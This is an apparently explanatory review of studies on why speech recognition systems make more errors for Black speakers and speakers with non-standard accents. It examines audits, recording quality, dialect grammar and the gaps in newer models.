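where the sum runs from the second word to the last and P is the probability that the model gives to each word after seeing the words before it. Suppose a phrase has four words and the model gives the second, third and fourth probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means that the text was easier to predict.

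The companies' language models were not available, so the researchers used three public ones, which they thought were probably similar. They ran these on the human transcripts, which removed any effect of pronunciation.

| Language model | Perplexity, Black speakers | Perplexity, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 115 | 153 |
| GPT | 52 | 68 |
| GPT-2 | 45 | 55 |

The Black speakers' words were easier for all three models to predict. If the commercial models behaved the same way, they should have made the Black speakers' snippets easier to transcribe.

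This was surprising, because the same models did poorly on the grammar of African American English. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor", and 570 for "where they from" and 20 for "where are they from". Average perplexity was still lower for the Black speakers, partly because they used fewer different words (5,651, compared with 6,280 for the white speakers), and a smaller range of words is easier to predict.

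To estimate the size of this effect, we can use the perplexity the researchers calculated for a crude model that predicts each word only from how common it is. That perplexity was 386 for the Black speakers and 452 for the white speakers, a difference of 15 percent, compared with 18 percent for GPT-2. The Black speakers' narrower range of words could therefore account for most of GPT-2's advantage on their text, so that advantage does not show that GPT-2 handles African American English well.

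The perplexity test shows only that the Black speakers' text was not harder to predict overall. A language model could still cause errors where dialect grammar appears, for instance by turning "he a pastor" into "he's a pastor". Such errors were probably too few to matter much in this audit, because the coded snippets averaged only one grammatical feature per 94 words. Even if each feature caused two errors, that would add about 2 percentage points to the word error rate. This count is arguably better evidence than the perplexity figures against grammar as the main cause, because it does not depend on stand-in models.

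### Comparing identical phrases

To compare Black and white speakers more directly, the researchers searched the interviews for identical phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", spoken by a Black and a white person of the same gender and about the same age. They found 206 matches. The last two rows of the table compare the average for these phrases with the average for the full snippets.

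| Service | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 | 16 | 2.3 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 | 11 | 2.1 |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Average, identical phrases | 0.19 | 0.10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Average, full snippets | 0.35 | 0.19 | 16 | 1.8 |

On these phrases, the ratio between the two groups' error rates stays near two, but the gap falls from 16 percentage points to about 10. The paper's abstract calls the racial gap "equally large", which is true only of the ratio. Goel, one of the paper's co-authors, is more precise in the slides *Designing for Equity*, describing the error rates as about twice as large for Black speakers. Google is an exception, with an error rate about one and a half times as high for Black speakers.

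A large gap remains when the wording is the same, but the test can't show how much of the original 16-point gap came from sound and how much from wording. The 6-point drop can't simply be attributed to word choice, because short, common phrases are easier to transcribe for all speakers, and the white speakers' error rate also fell by about half. Halving every error rate also halves the gap in points, whatever caused the gap.

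Matching phrases also leaves out most dialect grammar, because white Californians are unlikely to use phrases such as "he a pastor". The result is strong evidence that sound alone can produce a gap, but it doesn't measure how much grammar adds.

The low error rates on these phrases are easy to mistake for the audit's main result. In a table of earlier research, Kuhn and colleagues list four error rates from this audit: 13 percent for Amazon, 14 for Google, 16 for IBM and 10 for Microsoft. Those match the averages of the two groups on the identical phrases. On the full snippets, Microsoft's average was 21 percent.

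### From sound to training data

Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models performed poorly on the pronunciation and rhythm of African American English, and that the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data. The results on identical phrases support the first conclusion if the recordings were of similar quality. An acoustic model processes all the sound in a recording, including hiss and echo, so worse recordings of Black speakers would have produced the same pattern.

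The training data explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the researchers had not seen any company's data. Tatman had made a similar argument in 2017, reasoning that no dialect is inherently harder to understand and that human listeners get better at an unfamiliar one with exposure, so software should too. She also pointed out that widely used public speech collections were unbalanced. About 69 percent of the speech in one, TIMIT, came from men, and another, Switchboard, had too few women, Southerners and people without a college education.

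In the 2020 audit, women had fewer errors than men. If the companies' data had the same shortage of women, women should have had more errors, so the amount of data from a group can't be all that matters. How much speech varies within the group and how clearly its members speak probably matter as well.

The division between acoustic and language models also applies best to hybrid systems, which combine separate models. Most commercial services still used hybrid systems when Kuhn and colleagues wrote. Newer "end-to-end" systems use a single network trained for the whole task, which makes it harder to attribute an error to one part. All the error rates date from 2019, but *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that gaps between accents persisted across 16 systems released from 2021 to 2025.

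### Different regions and recordings

The main weakness of the audit, as Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged, is that all the white speakers were from California and all the Black speakers from the eastern United States. Part of the gap could therefore be regional. The services might also have made more errors with white speakers from eastern North Carolina than with white Californians, but the sample included no white speakers from there.

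The researchers gave two reasons for thinking that African American English was the main cause of the gap: error rates rose with dialect density, and they were similar in Sacramento, a city, and Humboldt County, which is rural. The second reason is weak, because speech in the two California locations could be similar enough to produce similar error rates and still differ from Southern speech. Rochester provides better evidence. Its Black speakers also live in the East, but they used few dialect features and the services made few errors on their speech, so an eastern location alone doesn't produce a high error rate. Because Rochester is in the North, though, this doesn't rule out an effect of Southern speech.

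Linguists recorded the Princeville interviews on cassette in 2004 and digitized them later, while all the other interviews were digital recordings from 2014 to 2017. Koenecke and colleagues thought the difference in format was unlikely to affect their main results, and the figures by site partly support this view. Washington's interviews were recorded digitally in 2016, yet its median error rate was 13 points higher than Sacramento's and 16 points higher than Humboldt County's. Cassettes can't explain those gaps, although microphones, rooms and background noise can also vary between digital recordings.

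Koenecke and colleagues asked for future tests on Black and white speakers from the same region. Researchers at the University of Washington later ran such a test in the Pacific Northwest, described in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025). In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (2024), Li, Cohen and Pakhomov examined whether differences between the CORAAL recordings had distorted the audit's results.

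## Whether dialect, region or recording quality explains the racial gap in speech

Differences in region or recording quality could account for some of the 16-point gap between Black and white speakers in the 2020 audit, which Koenecke and colleagues attributed to African American English. Li and colleagues studied recording quality using CORAAL, the collection that supplied the audit's Black speakers.

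### Confounding by provenance

Any errors caused by poor recordings can be mistaken for an effect of dialect if the worst recordings come from the places where people use the most dialect features. Li and colleagues called this "confounding by provenance", because dialect and recording quality both depend on where a recording comes from.

They transcribed the 231 interviews in the 2021 version of CORAAL with Whisper, a free OpenAI speech recognizer trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. The table gives word error rates in percent for the full interviews, including the interviewers' speech. The paper's list has three of the rates under the wrong sites, so the table uses the sites given in the paper's discussion.

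| Site | Recording | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Princeville | Cassette tape | 33.2 |
| Lower East Side, New York City | Digital, no separate microphone for the interviewee | 26.6 |
| Washington, DC, 1968–69 | Reel-to-reel tape | 22.1 |
| Atlanta | Digital | 21.1 |
| Washington, DC, newer interviews | Digital | 19.8 |
| Valdosta, Georgia | Digital | 19.1 |
| Rochester | Digital | 13.7 |

The three sites with the weakest recordings had the three highest error rates. But the error rate for the 1960s tapes was only about 2 points higher than for newer digital recordings from the same city, so tape doesn't always cause many more errors. The microphone may matter more. The Lower East Side's error rate was nearly double Rochester's, although both sets of recordings are digital and come from New York State.

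The clearest sign of a recording problem was in the Princeville data. When Li and colleagues fed Whisper one utterance at a time, its error rate was 56 percent for Princeville and 25 to 27 percent for the two sites in Georgia. They then tested it on 316 utterances from *This Side of the River*, a documentary with professionally recorded interviews of Princeville residents, and the error rate was 29 percent.

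Equipment may not be the only reason for this very large difference between people from the same small town. Film-makers choose which answers to keep and probably prefer clear ones, and people may speak more formally on camera. The film is also on YouTube, so it could have been in Whisper's training data. Whisper's error rate for the Princeville interviews also rose from 33 percent on the full recordings to 56 percent when the audio was cut into separate utterances, although the interviewers' speech may have lowered the first figure.

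Princeville's language is unusual as well. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on each site's transcripts and measured how well it predicted, letter by letter, the transcripts from the other sites. All six models trained on other sites did worst on Princeville's text. A high error rate in Princeville could therefore come from the speech, the recording quality or both, and the CORAAL recordings alone aren't enough to tell which.

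### How much of the gap survives

Li and colleagues tested no white speakers, so their study can't provide a corrected racial gap, but the 2020 audit's figures for each site allow a rough estimate. Weighting each site's median error rate by its number of speakers gives about 31 percent for Black speakers and 16 percent for white speakers, a gap of 15 points. If better equipment had cut Princeville's error rate by as much as the documentary did, from 38 to about 20 percent, the gap would be about 10 points. Leaving out Princeville would make the gap 12 points.

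By this estimate, Princeville's tapes account for at most a third of the gap. The estimate assumes that the digital recordings from Washington and Rochester were as good as those from California, which nobody appears to have checked.

*Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Martin and Tang, 2020) estimated the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the speech relative to the background noise, for 3,350 clips from CORAAL. The ratio had no consistent effect on the accuracy of the two systems tested. However, it may not capture echo or the muffled sound of an old tape.

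In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a different collection, AphasiaBank. It contains interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and with a comparison group. In October 2023 they ran the recordings through six services, from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI. After they used a regression to control for background noise, pauses, aphasia, age, gender and education, the word error rate was still 4.9 percentage points higher for African American speakers than for white speakers, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

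This is good evidence that noise and pauses don't explain the whole gap. It doesn't show that they explain the other 11 of the audit's 16 points, because the services were four years newer than the audit's and the participants did assigned tasks such as retelling a story. AphasiaBank also doesn't systematically record dialect, so the African American speakers may have used few features of African American English.

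### What fine-tuning changed

If a recognizer makes errors because it was trained on too little speech in a dialect, training it on more should reduce them. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper, or trained it further, on half of the CORAAL utterances. Its average error rate on utterances they had held back fell from 34 to 27 percent.

Whisper has an encoder, which processes the sound, and a decoder, which turns the encoder's output into text. Li and colleagues trained only the decoder, so the improvement came without any change in how Whisper processes sound. Unfamiliar wording may therefore have caused many of the errors, but the decoder could also have learned how CORAAL's transcribers spell things and whether they write down repeated words. Because the researchers divided the data by utterance, the decoder could have learned about individual speakers too.

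The fine-tuned version had an error rate of 82 percent on the documentary, compared with 29 percent before fine-tuning. It had apparently learned something specific to CORAAL rather than African American English in general. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) had more success with recordings of Black and white tutors, where fine-tuning on Black speech reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

### Black and white speakers from the same region

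Differences in region are easier to remove than differences in recording quality, because researchers can choose speakers who live in the same place. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* did this with recordings from Washington State of two men and two women from each of four groups: African American, white, ChicanX (people of Mexican descent) and Yakama, a Native American people of the region. Everyone read words from a list in the sentence "write ___ today", so vocabulary and grammar could not differ between groups. The table shows word error rates in percent for four services in 2022.

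| Group | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 14 | 7 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| African American | 24 | 9 | 26 | 21 | 20 |
| Yakama | 24 | 12 | 23 | 23 | 21 |
| ChicanX | 24 | 13 | 21 | 35 | 23 |

The average gap between African American and white speakers was 5 points, but the gap ranged from zero for IBM and 2 points for Amazon to 10 points for Apple and Google. African American speakers were not the worst-served group on average. IBM did far worse on ChicanX speakers than on any other group.

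Four speakers per group are too few to settle whether a gap exists in the wider population. Eight people can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. Even if all four African American speakers had higher error rates than all four white speakers, a split that clean, in either direction, would happen by chance in 2 of the 70, or about 3 percent. The paper reports a probability below 0.1 percent for its group differences, but that figure depends on the assumptions of a statistical model. One person with an unusual voice or a badly placed microphone could change a group's average by several points.

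Subtracting the 5-point gap from the audit's 16 points also wouldn't give the effect of region, because people reading a list speak more carefully and use fewer dialect features than people in conversation. The African American speakers may also have used fewer of these features than people in Princeville.

The paper attributes the gap mainly to vowel pronunciation. For example, some speakers pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently, a distinction that many people in the western United States no longer make, and some pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike. The published counts, which cover these two vowel patterns and dropped final consonants, don't support this explanation. Across the four services, only 36 of the 6,305 errors on African American speakers' words coincided with any of the three features, compared with 26 of 4,951 for white speakers. The services made 1,354 more errors on the African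 American speakers, and the three features can account for about ten of those extra errors. Since everyone read the same words, the errors must still come mostly from sound or recording, but the study did not identify which sounds caused them.

An earlier study used the same collection of recordings, including conversation. Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew (2022), in *Uneven success*, tested Microsoft's service and coded its errors for 18 features of pronunciation. It made more errors on the non-white speakers, but the 18 features accounted for only 20 percent of all errors. Wassink (2021), in *Uneven success*, a talk on the same project, gave preliminary figures for 16 people:

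| Group | Speakers | Errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | 1.6 |
| African American | 3 | 3.6 |
| Yakama | 6 | 6.3 |
| ChicanX | 3 | 6.6 |

These are hand-coded errors, not word error rates, so they can't be compared with the figures for the other services. The differences between white speakers and the Yakama and ChicanX groups were statistically significant, but the talk reported no such result for African American speakers. In every group, the service made fewer errors when people read aloud or played word games than when they talked freely. Word lists therefore probably understate the errors people encounter in conversation.

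The talk also broke down the errors by type. Specific dialect features accounted for about 7 percent of the errors on African American speakers' words, and other vowel errors for 4 percent. Sound errors that fit no category made up 28 percent. The rest included proper names, words run together in fast speech, such as "lotta", and errors the coders could not classify. The well-known features of African American English may be a small part of the problem, even if most of the problem is in the sound of the speech.

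Regional dialect can cause many errors even when race is not the issue. In *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, Serditova and Tang (2026) tested speech recognition on the speech of people from one city in north-east England. They tried four recognizers on a sample and kept the best, from Rev AI, which still had an average word error rate of 32 percent. They examined more than 3,000 errors they could connect with the dialect. Most came from pronunciation, and others came from local words and grammar. They didn't count errors caused by noise or overlapping speech, so their results can't be used to compare the effects of dialect and recording quality.

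This result makes it more plausible that region contributed to the gap in the 2020 audit. Serditova and Tang also cite research that found recurrent errors on Appalachian English, a stigmatized American dialect. A better test would record ordinary conversation among Black and white people in the same Southern town, using the same microphones.

### Habitual "be"

The strongest evidence that grammar matters comes from the word "be". In African American English, "I be in my office by 7:30" means that the speaker is usually there by then. This habitual "be" has the same basic pronunciation as the "be" in "I'll be in my office by 7:30", so a recognizer that handled all grammar equally well should recognize both with about the same accuracy.

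Martin and Tang collected 376 examples of habitual "be" and 2,974 other uses of "be" from CORAAL. They tested Google's service and a free system called DeepSpeech, once on the utterance that contained the word and once on the speaker's whole turn. The table shows the percentage of cases each system got right.

| System and recording | Habitual "be" | Other "be" |
|---|---|---|
| Google, utterance | 32.7 | 71.6 |
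| Google, whole turn | 28.5 | 76.9 |
| DeepSpeech, utterance | 8.0 | 39.2 |
| DeepSpeech, whole turn | 14.9 | 49.3 |

Google's system and DeepSpeech both did much worse on habitual "be" than on other uses of "be", and the difference remained after Martin and Tang accounted for noise, speaking speed, the amount of surrounding speech and errors in nearby words. When given the whole turn, Google's system improved on the other uses but not on habitual "be". This may be because its language model uses context to guess the next word but was trained mostly on other kinds of English, although DeepSpeech improved on both uses with the same added context.

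The words around habitual "be" had more errors too. Google's error rate was 55 percent just before the word and 48 percent just after it, compared with 37 and 35 percent around other uses of "be". With the other factors held constant, this effect remained in only some of the tests.

These results conflict with a purely acoustic explanation of the gap. Koenecke and colleagues had found that language models predicted the Black speakers' words well on average, but models can do well on average and still handle one construction badly. The test doesn't fully isolate grammar, because a person who uses habitual "be" may also be speaking less formally at that moment, with more dialect pronunciation. The scoring was also strict. If the software wrote "I'll be" for "I be", Martin and Tang counted it as wrong, even though "be" was there.

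Habitual "be" is also too rare to explain much of the overall gap. The 376 examples came from about 105 hours of recordings, or fewer than four per hour. At the speaking rate in CORAAL's older Washington interviews, that is about one in 2,700 words. Even if each example caused five errors, together they would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the word error rate. Other grammatical features would add more. Habitual "be" matters mainly because misrecognizing it changes the meaning.

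### Rhythm

In *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai and Holliday (2023) had 20 Black high school students from Pennsylvania and 19 white adults from Pennsylvania and Tennessee read the same paragraph. They transcribed the recordings with a service from Deepgram, whose word error rate was about 8 percentage points higher for the Black students.

They measured rhythm in seven ways. The measure that mattered most was the variation in how long a speaker's vowels last, adjusted for speed:

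variation = 100 × standard deviation of vowel lengths / average vowel length

If three vowels last 50, 100 and 150 milliseconds, the average is 100, the standard deviation is 50 and the variation is 50. If all three last 100 milliseconds, the variation is zero.

Phrases with more variation in rhythm had more errors among the Black students but slightly fewer among the white adults. Lai and Holliday concluded that rhythm helps explain why recognizers fail on African American English, and suggested that developers add information about timing to their acoustic models.

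The study's figures make it doubtful that this kind of rhythm explains the gap, because the Black students' vowels varied less on average than the white adults' did. If more variation causes more errors for Black speakers, their lower average should have reduced their error rate. Rhythm may help predict which of a Black speaker's phrases a recognizer will get wrong without explaining why Black speakers have more errors overall. The relationship was also weak. The paper reports that rhythm and group together explained 45 percent of the variation in error rates, but its published test statistic implies about 9 percent.

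The groups also differed in age and recording conditions. The Black speakers were students aged 15 to 19, recorded at school, while the white speakers were adults aged 19 to 61, recorded over the internet. Grammar can't explain the 8-point gap because everyone read the same text, but either of these differences could explain part of it.

### Dropped consonants

Many speakers of African American English drop the last consonant of words like "test" and "cold". In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2025) measured how this, and pronouncing "-ing" as "-in", affected speech recognition in 34 hours of CORAAL interviews from Washington, recorded in 1968 and 1969. They transcribed the interviews with wav2vec 2.0, a free model, and used a program to detect the two pronunciations. Each raised the word error rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Nobody checked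 the program's decisions by hand, so detection mistakes may have obscured the effect.

Adding a separate language model reduced the number of target words the system got wrong from 12,734 to 8,283. A model that better predicts likely wording can therefore correct errors that begin with an unclear sound. When a system has both kinds of model, an error can't always be attributed to just one. The improvement would probably be smaller elsewhere, because this language model was trained on transcripts of the same interviews.

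A speech model turns each short piece of sound into a list of numbers, which it recalculates in a series of layers. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) trained a small classifier, called a probe, to find out what information those numbers contain. They used 6,760 words from 156 speakers in Washington and Detroit and left the speech models unchanged.

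The first probe classified whether a speaker had pronounced or dropped the final consonant, usually with 70 to 80 percent accuracy. Another probe was trained to identify a "t" or "d" that the speaker had dropped after an "n", using only the numbers for the "n". When tested on fully pronounced words, it distinguished "nt" from "nd" with up to about 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

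Mojarad and Tang concluded that both models retain traces of the missing consonant. If so, dropped consonants shouldn't seriously hinder the part of a model that processes sound, and errors on such words may arise later, when the model chooses its text. That would fit the small effect in their earlier study. It counts against dropped consonants as the main cause of the gap, but not against other acoustic causes, such as vowels.

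The probe may have succeeded by identifying words rather than detecting the faint trace of a consonant. The training and test data shared no speakers but could share words, so the probe could have learned to identify those words if the models had already recognized them from context. The study also did not measure transcription errors or include white speakers for comparison. People drop these consonants in many varieties of English, and in the word lists from Washington State, white speakers dropped them slightly more often than African American speakers.

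### Clean-up rules and reference transcripts

An audit's result also depends on how the auditors clean up the transcripts before counting errors. Mei and colleagues compared five versions of this clean-up, from removing nothing to removing fillers, word fragments, and repeated words and phrases.

For speakers with aphasia, Whisper beat Amazon's service under the lightest clean-up rules, but Amazon's service beat Whisper under the heaviest. One reason may be that Amazon's service kept fillers and fragments that others removed. The average error rates under the different rules were within 2 points of each other, so the choice of rules can easily reorder services with similar error rates but is unlikely to create a racial gap of 16 points. Mei and colleagues did not test how the rules affect the racial gap.

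OpenAI based the clean-up software for Whisper on the steps that Koenecke and colleagues used in their audit, so a questionable choice in those steps could affect many later results in the same way.

Auditors check the software against a human reference transcript, which can either keep the speaker's dialect or change it to standard grammar. Suppose someone says "he a pastor" and the software writes "he's a pastor". Against an exact transcript, this counts as one error in three words. If the transcriber had changed the sentence to standard grammar, the same output would count as perfect, and software that wrote exactly what the person said would be marked wrong. Auditors who want to know whether a service transcribes a dialect faithfully need the exact transcript.

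Mei and colleagues argue that auditors should ask the people concerned. All six people with aphasia who answered the researchers' question preferred the most heavily cleaned text because it best matched what they had meant to say. Speakers of African American English might answer differently if the clean-up removed their grammar as well as their stumbles. The researchers warn that standard rules may erase features that carry meaning.

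### Other ways to measure errors

The averaging method can also change the size of a gap. Mei and colleagues calculated one error rate from all of a group's words, then calculated a rate for each recording and averaged those. The second method gave rates 4 to 9 points higher because it counts short recordings as much as long ones. The gap between people with and without aphasia changed much less, from 6–10 points to 6–12. It is therefore risky to compare one group's rate from one study with another group's rate from a different study.

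Li and colleagues also used a language model to score how similar in meaning the human and machine transcripts were. In one of their examples, a speaker says "on the on the rise" and the software writes "on the rise". They put the error rate at 0.67, but two missing words out of five make 0.4. Either figure is high for a transcript that has lost nothing important. Of 766 CORAAL utterances with error rates above 80 percent, 247 still had at least moderate similarity. The other two-thirds did not, so most of the worst transcripts had probably lost much of their meaning.

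*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* also compared individual speech sounds in the word lists from Washington State, which gave error rates 42 to 54 percent lower than comparing whole words. A wrong word usually contains some of the right sounds, whatever caused the mistake, so the lower rates do not confirm, as the paper says they do, that acoustic models cause the racial gap.

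The services still did worse for speakers with aphasia on every alternative measure that Mei and colleagues tried. They also looked for hallucinations, which are passages that the software invents. An invented sentence can do more harm than several misspelled words. Mei and colleagues confirmed 56, all by Whisper, and 53 of them occurred in recordings of people with aphasia. The estimated odds of a hallucination were about a third higher for African American than for white speakers, but this difference could be due to chance.

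## Whether newer speech recognition systems have narrower gaps

The 2020 audit attributed the racial gap to the services' acoustic models. Since then, single neural networks trained on far more audio have largely replaced systems with separate acoustic and language models, according to Roll and Graham's *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025). The audit's explanation may therefore not apply to the newer systems.

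The newer systems differ in how much they rely on patterns in written language, as Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* In its basic form, wav2vec 2.0 turns sound into letters without a language model. Whisper learns the patterns of a language from the transcripts in its training data. The newest systems pass the sound to a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text. Most of that text is standard English, so these systems might "correct" a dialect or fill in unclear sound with the wrong words.

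### Black and white speakers reading the same sentences

Ginjala and colleagues tested nine free models on Fair-Speech, a Meta collection of about 26,500 recordings of Americans from seven ethnic groups. The speakers read the same sentences aloud, so differences in vocabulary and grammar can't explain a gap. The table gives word error rates in percent for Black and white speakers, with the gap and ratio calculated from those rates.

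| Model | Language model | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | None | 41.6 | 26.3 | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper small | Learned from transcripts | 18.6 | 10.5 | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper medium | Learned from transcripts | 12.4 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | Learned from transcripts | 10.2 | 9.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR, smaller | Large language model | 11.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
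| Qwen3-ASR, larger | Large language model | 8.5 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen | Large language model | 11.7 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Granite, smaller | Large language model | 13.4 | 10.0 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Granite, larger | Large language model | 12.1 | 7.6 | 4.5 | 1.6 |

All nine models made more errors on Black speakers than on any other group. The gap between Black and white speakers was statistically significant for every model except Whisper large-v3.

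Whether the gap has narrowed depends on how one measures it. Between wav2vec 2.0 and the larger Qwen model, the error rate for Black speakers fell from 41.6 to 8.5 percent, and the gap between Black and white speakers shrank from 15 percentage points to 6. But the ratio of their error rates nearly doubled, because the rate for white speakers fell by a larger proportion. Black speakers get far better transcripts from the Qwen model, but they still have to correct three times as many words as white speakers do. The ratio is also very sensitive to small changes when one group's error rate is close to zero. One more error per 100 words for white speakers would lower Qwen's ratio from 3.0 to about 2.2.

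Whisper large-v3 has almost no gap between Black and white speakers, but mainly because it did badly on white speakers. Its error rate for them was 9.4 percent, compared with 3.3 percent for Asian speakers. The larger Qwen model has a wider gap but made fewer errors on both Black and white speakers, so Black users would be better off with it. Age may partly explain Whisper's high error rate for white speakers. Whisper made more than twice as many errors on people aged 46 to 65 as on people aged 18 to 22, while the Qwen model did best on the older group. If the white participants were older on average, that would have raised Whisper's error rate for them.

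Ginjala and colleagues concluded that large language models do not widen racial gaps. They compared the worst-served of the seven groups with the best-served, and found a ratio of 2.3 for the larger Granite model and 3.1 to 4.0 for the Whisper models. But the best-served group was rarely white. Comparing Black speakers only with white speakers gives ratios of 1.1 to 1.8 for Whisper and 1.3 to 3.7 for the models with a large language model, which suggests that the gap is wider in the latter. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the language model, because the developers also used different training recordings.

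Because everyone read from a script, the test contains no sentences like "he a pastor" or with habitual "be", which a language model trained on standard English would be most likely to change. The balance of men and women may also have differed between ethnic groups. This could affect the measured gaps between groups, since the larger Qwen model made about twice as many errors on men as on women.

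### Conversation and commercial services

There is much less recent evidence on spontaneous African American English. Li and colleagues' tests of Whisper on CORAAL included no white speakers. Metzger and colleagues list the datasets that developers used to evaluate ten families of speech models released from 2021 to 2025, and CORAAL appears only for OpenAI's Whisper.

Results on CORAAL are also becoming harder to interpret as the software improves. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) compared several human transcripts of the same CORAAL recordings and found that they differed by 10 to 20 percent, measured in the same way as a word error rate. Whisper's error rate on CORAAL's newer Washington interviews was 19.8 percent. Some of those errors may only reflect different transcription habits, such as whether to write down every repeated word.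 If the transcribers of Black speakers' interviews were more literal than those of white speakers' interviews, the software would appear to have a larger racial gap than it does.

The latest comparison of Black and white speakers on commercial services appears to be one Mei and colleagues ran in October 2023, which found a gap of 4.9 points. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* tested older services, so both results may be out of date.

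Speech-capable assistants have gaps between accents too. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) measured how often OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live answered spoken questions incorrectly. OpenAI's model got 6.2 percent wrong when the speaker had a General American accent and 11.9 percent wrong with a Mandarin accent. The figures for Google's model were 5.4 and 10.2 percent. Both models' error rates were roughly twice as high with the Mandarin accent, although the gaps were only about 5 percentage points. These are not word error rates, since an assistant can mishear a word and still answer correctly. The test did not include African American English.

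### Sixteen systems released over four years

To see whether accent gaps close over time, Metzger and colleagues tested 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025. Fifteen are free to download, and the other is Google's Chirp 3. The researchers used eight datasets from four collections of accented English. They measured the gap in each dataset by subtracting the error rate for a standard accent from the rate for the accent with the highest average error rate. The standard accent was mainstream American English in seven datasets and southern British English in the other.

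The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish speakers compared with southern British ones, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers compared with Americans reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one of them, the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers still had a 10-point gap. In the other, the British and Irish dataset, the gap widened again with each of the most recent releases and ended at about its four-year average.

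Sixteen systems are too few to detect a modest trend. The correlation between release date and gap has to be stronger than about −0.5 to be statistically significant, so some of the other six gaps may have been shrinking slowly.

Metzger and colleagues also calculated what they call mean degradation. They compared each system with every earlier one, kept only the cases in which the later system was worse, and averaged the increases in the error rate. An invented example with four systems shows how this works:

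| System | Standard accent | Other accent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 18% | 12 |
| Second | 4% | 12% | 8 |
| Third | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| Fourth | 3% | 9% | 6 |

The third system did worse than the second, by 1 point for the standard accent and 3 points for the other. In every other comparison, the later system did at least as well as the earlier one.

In all eight real datasets, the worst-served accent had the higher mean degradation, and the difference was significant in six. On one list of short sentences, mean degradation was 14.1 points for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, and 2.7 points for Americans. Metzger and colleagues argue that developers notice when a new system gets worse at mainstream American English but seldom check other accents. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' reports considered accent diversity.

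This explanation is plausible, but mean degradation is weak evidence for it. In the invented example, the gap halves and the ratio stays at three, yet the second accent has three times the mean degradation. An accent with more errors will usually have larger swings in both directions. The largest increase, 65 points for Nkore speakers, came between a version of Whisper and MMS, which Meta built to cover more than a thousand languages. MMS is newer than that version of Whisper but isn't a replacement for it, so Whisper's users never had to accept the worse results.

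Choosing the worst accent in each dataset also makes the gaps look large, especially when there are few speakers. One collection has 102 second-language speakers with 21 first languages, or about five per language, so one or two people who are hard to transcribe could determine which accent has the most errors. All the Irish speakers were men, while half of the southern British recordings were of women. In the only dataset of unscripted speech, the American side of the comparison is a single recording of one of the researchers.

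The study is still good evidence that large accent gaps existed in systems released as late as 2025. It provides little evidence about race, which the researchers did not measure, and in seven of the eight datasets the speakers recognized least accurately had learned English as a second language.

### Larger models

Roll and Graham compared models of different sizes. One of their tests used the Speech Accent Archive, in which everyone reads the same paragraph. The smallest Whisper model had an error rate of 3.6 percent for native English speakers and 11.9 percent for non-native speakers. For the large model, the rates were 0.9 and 4.2 percent. The gap shrank from 8.3 to 3.3 percentage points, but the ratio of the two error rates rose from 3.3 to 4.7.

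Roll and Graham emphasize the ratio between the groups' error rates and conclude that better models can worsen inequity. Across all their recordings, they report that second-language speakers' error rate was 244 percent higher than native speakers' with the smallest Whisper model and 504 percent higher with the medium one. Those figures mix different kinds of recordings, including language learners' assessments that have no native-speaker counterpart. In the Speech Accent Archive, which gives a fairer comparison, the larger model reduced the error rate by more percentage points for second-language speakers than for native speakers.

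But larger models do not always help. In Ginjala and colleagues' tests on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, Whisper's error rate for Indian-accented speech fell from 17.6 percent with the small model to 13.2 with the medium one, then rose to 19.0 with large-v3. About half of large-v3's errors were words it had added. When one speaker read "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", the model wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". For American accents, large-v3 had a lower error rate than the smaller models, at 7.5 percent.

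On clear recordings of people reading, the larger Qwen model had an error rate of 7.8 percent for the same Indian-accented speech and 5.8 percent for American accents, a gap of 2 points. With moderate background noise, its error rate for Indian accents rose to 11.3 percent, while its rate for Canadian accents hardly changed.

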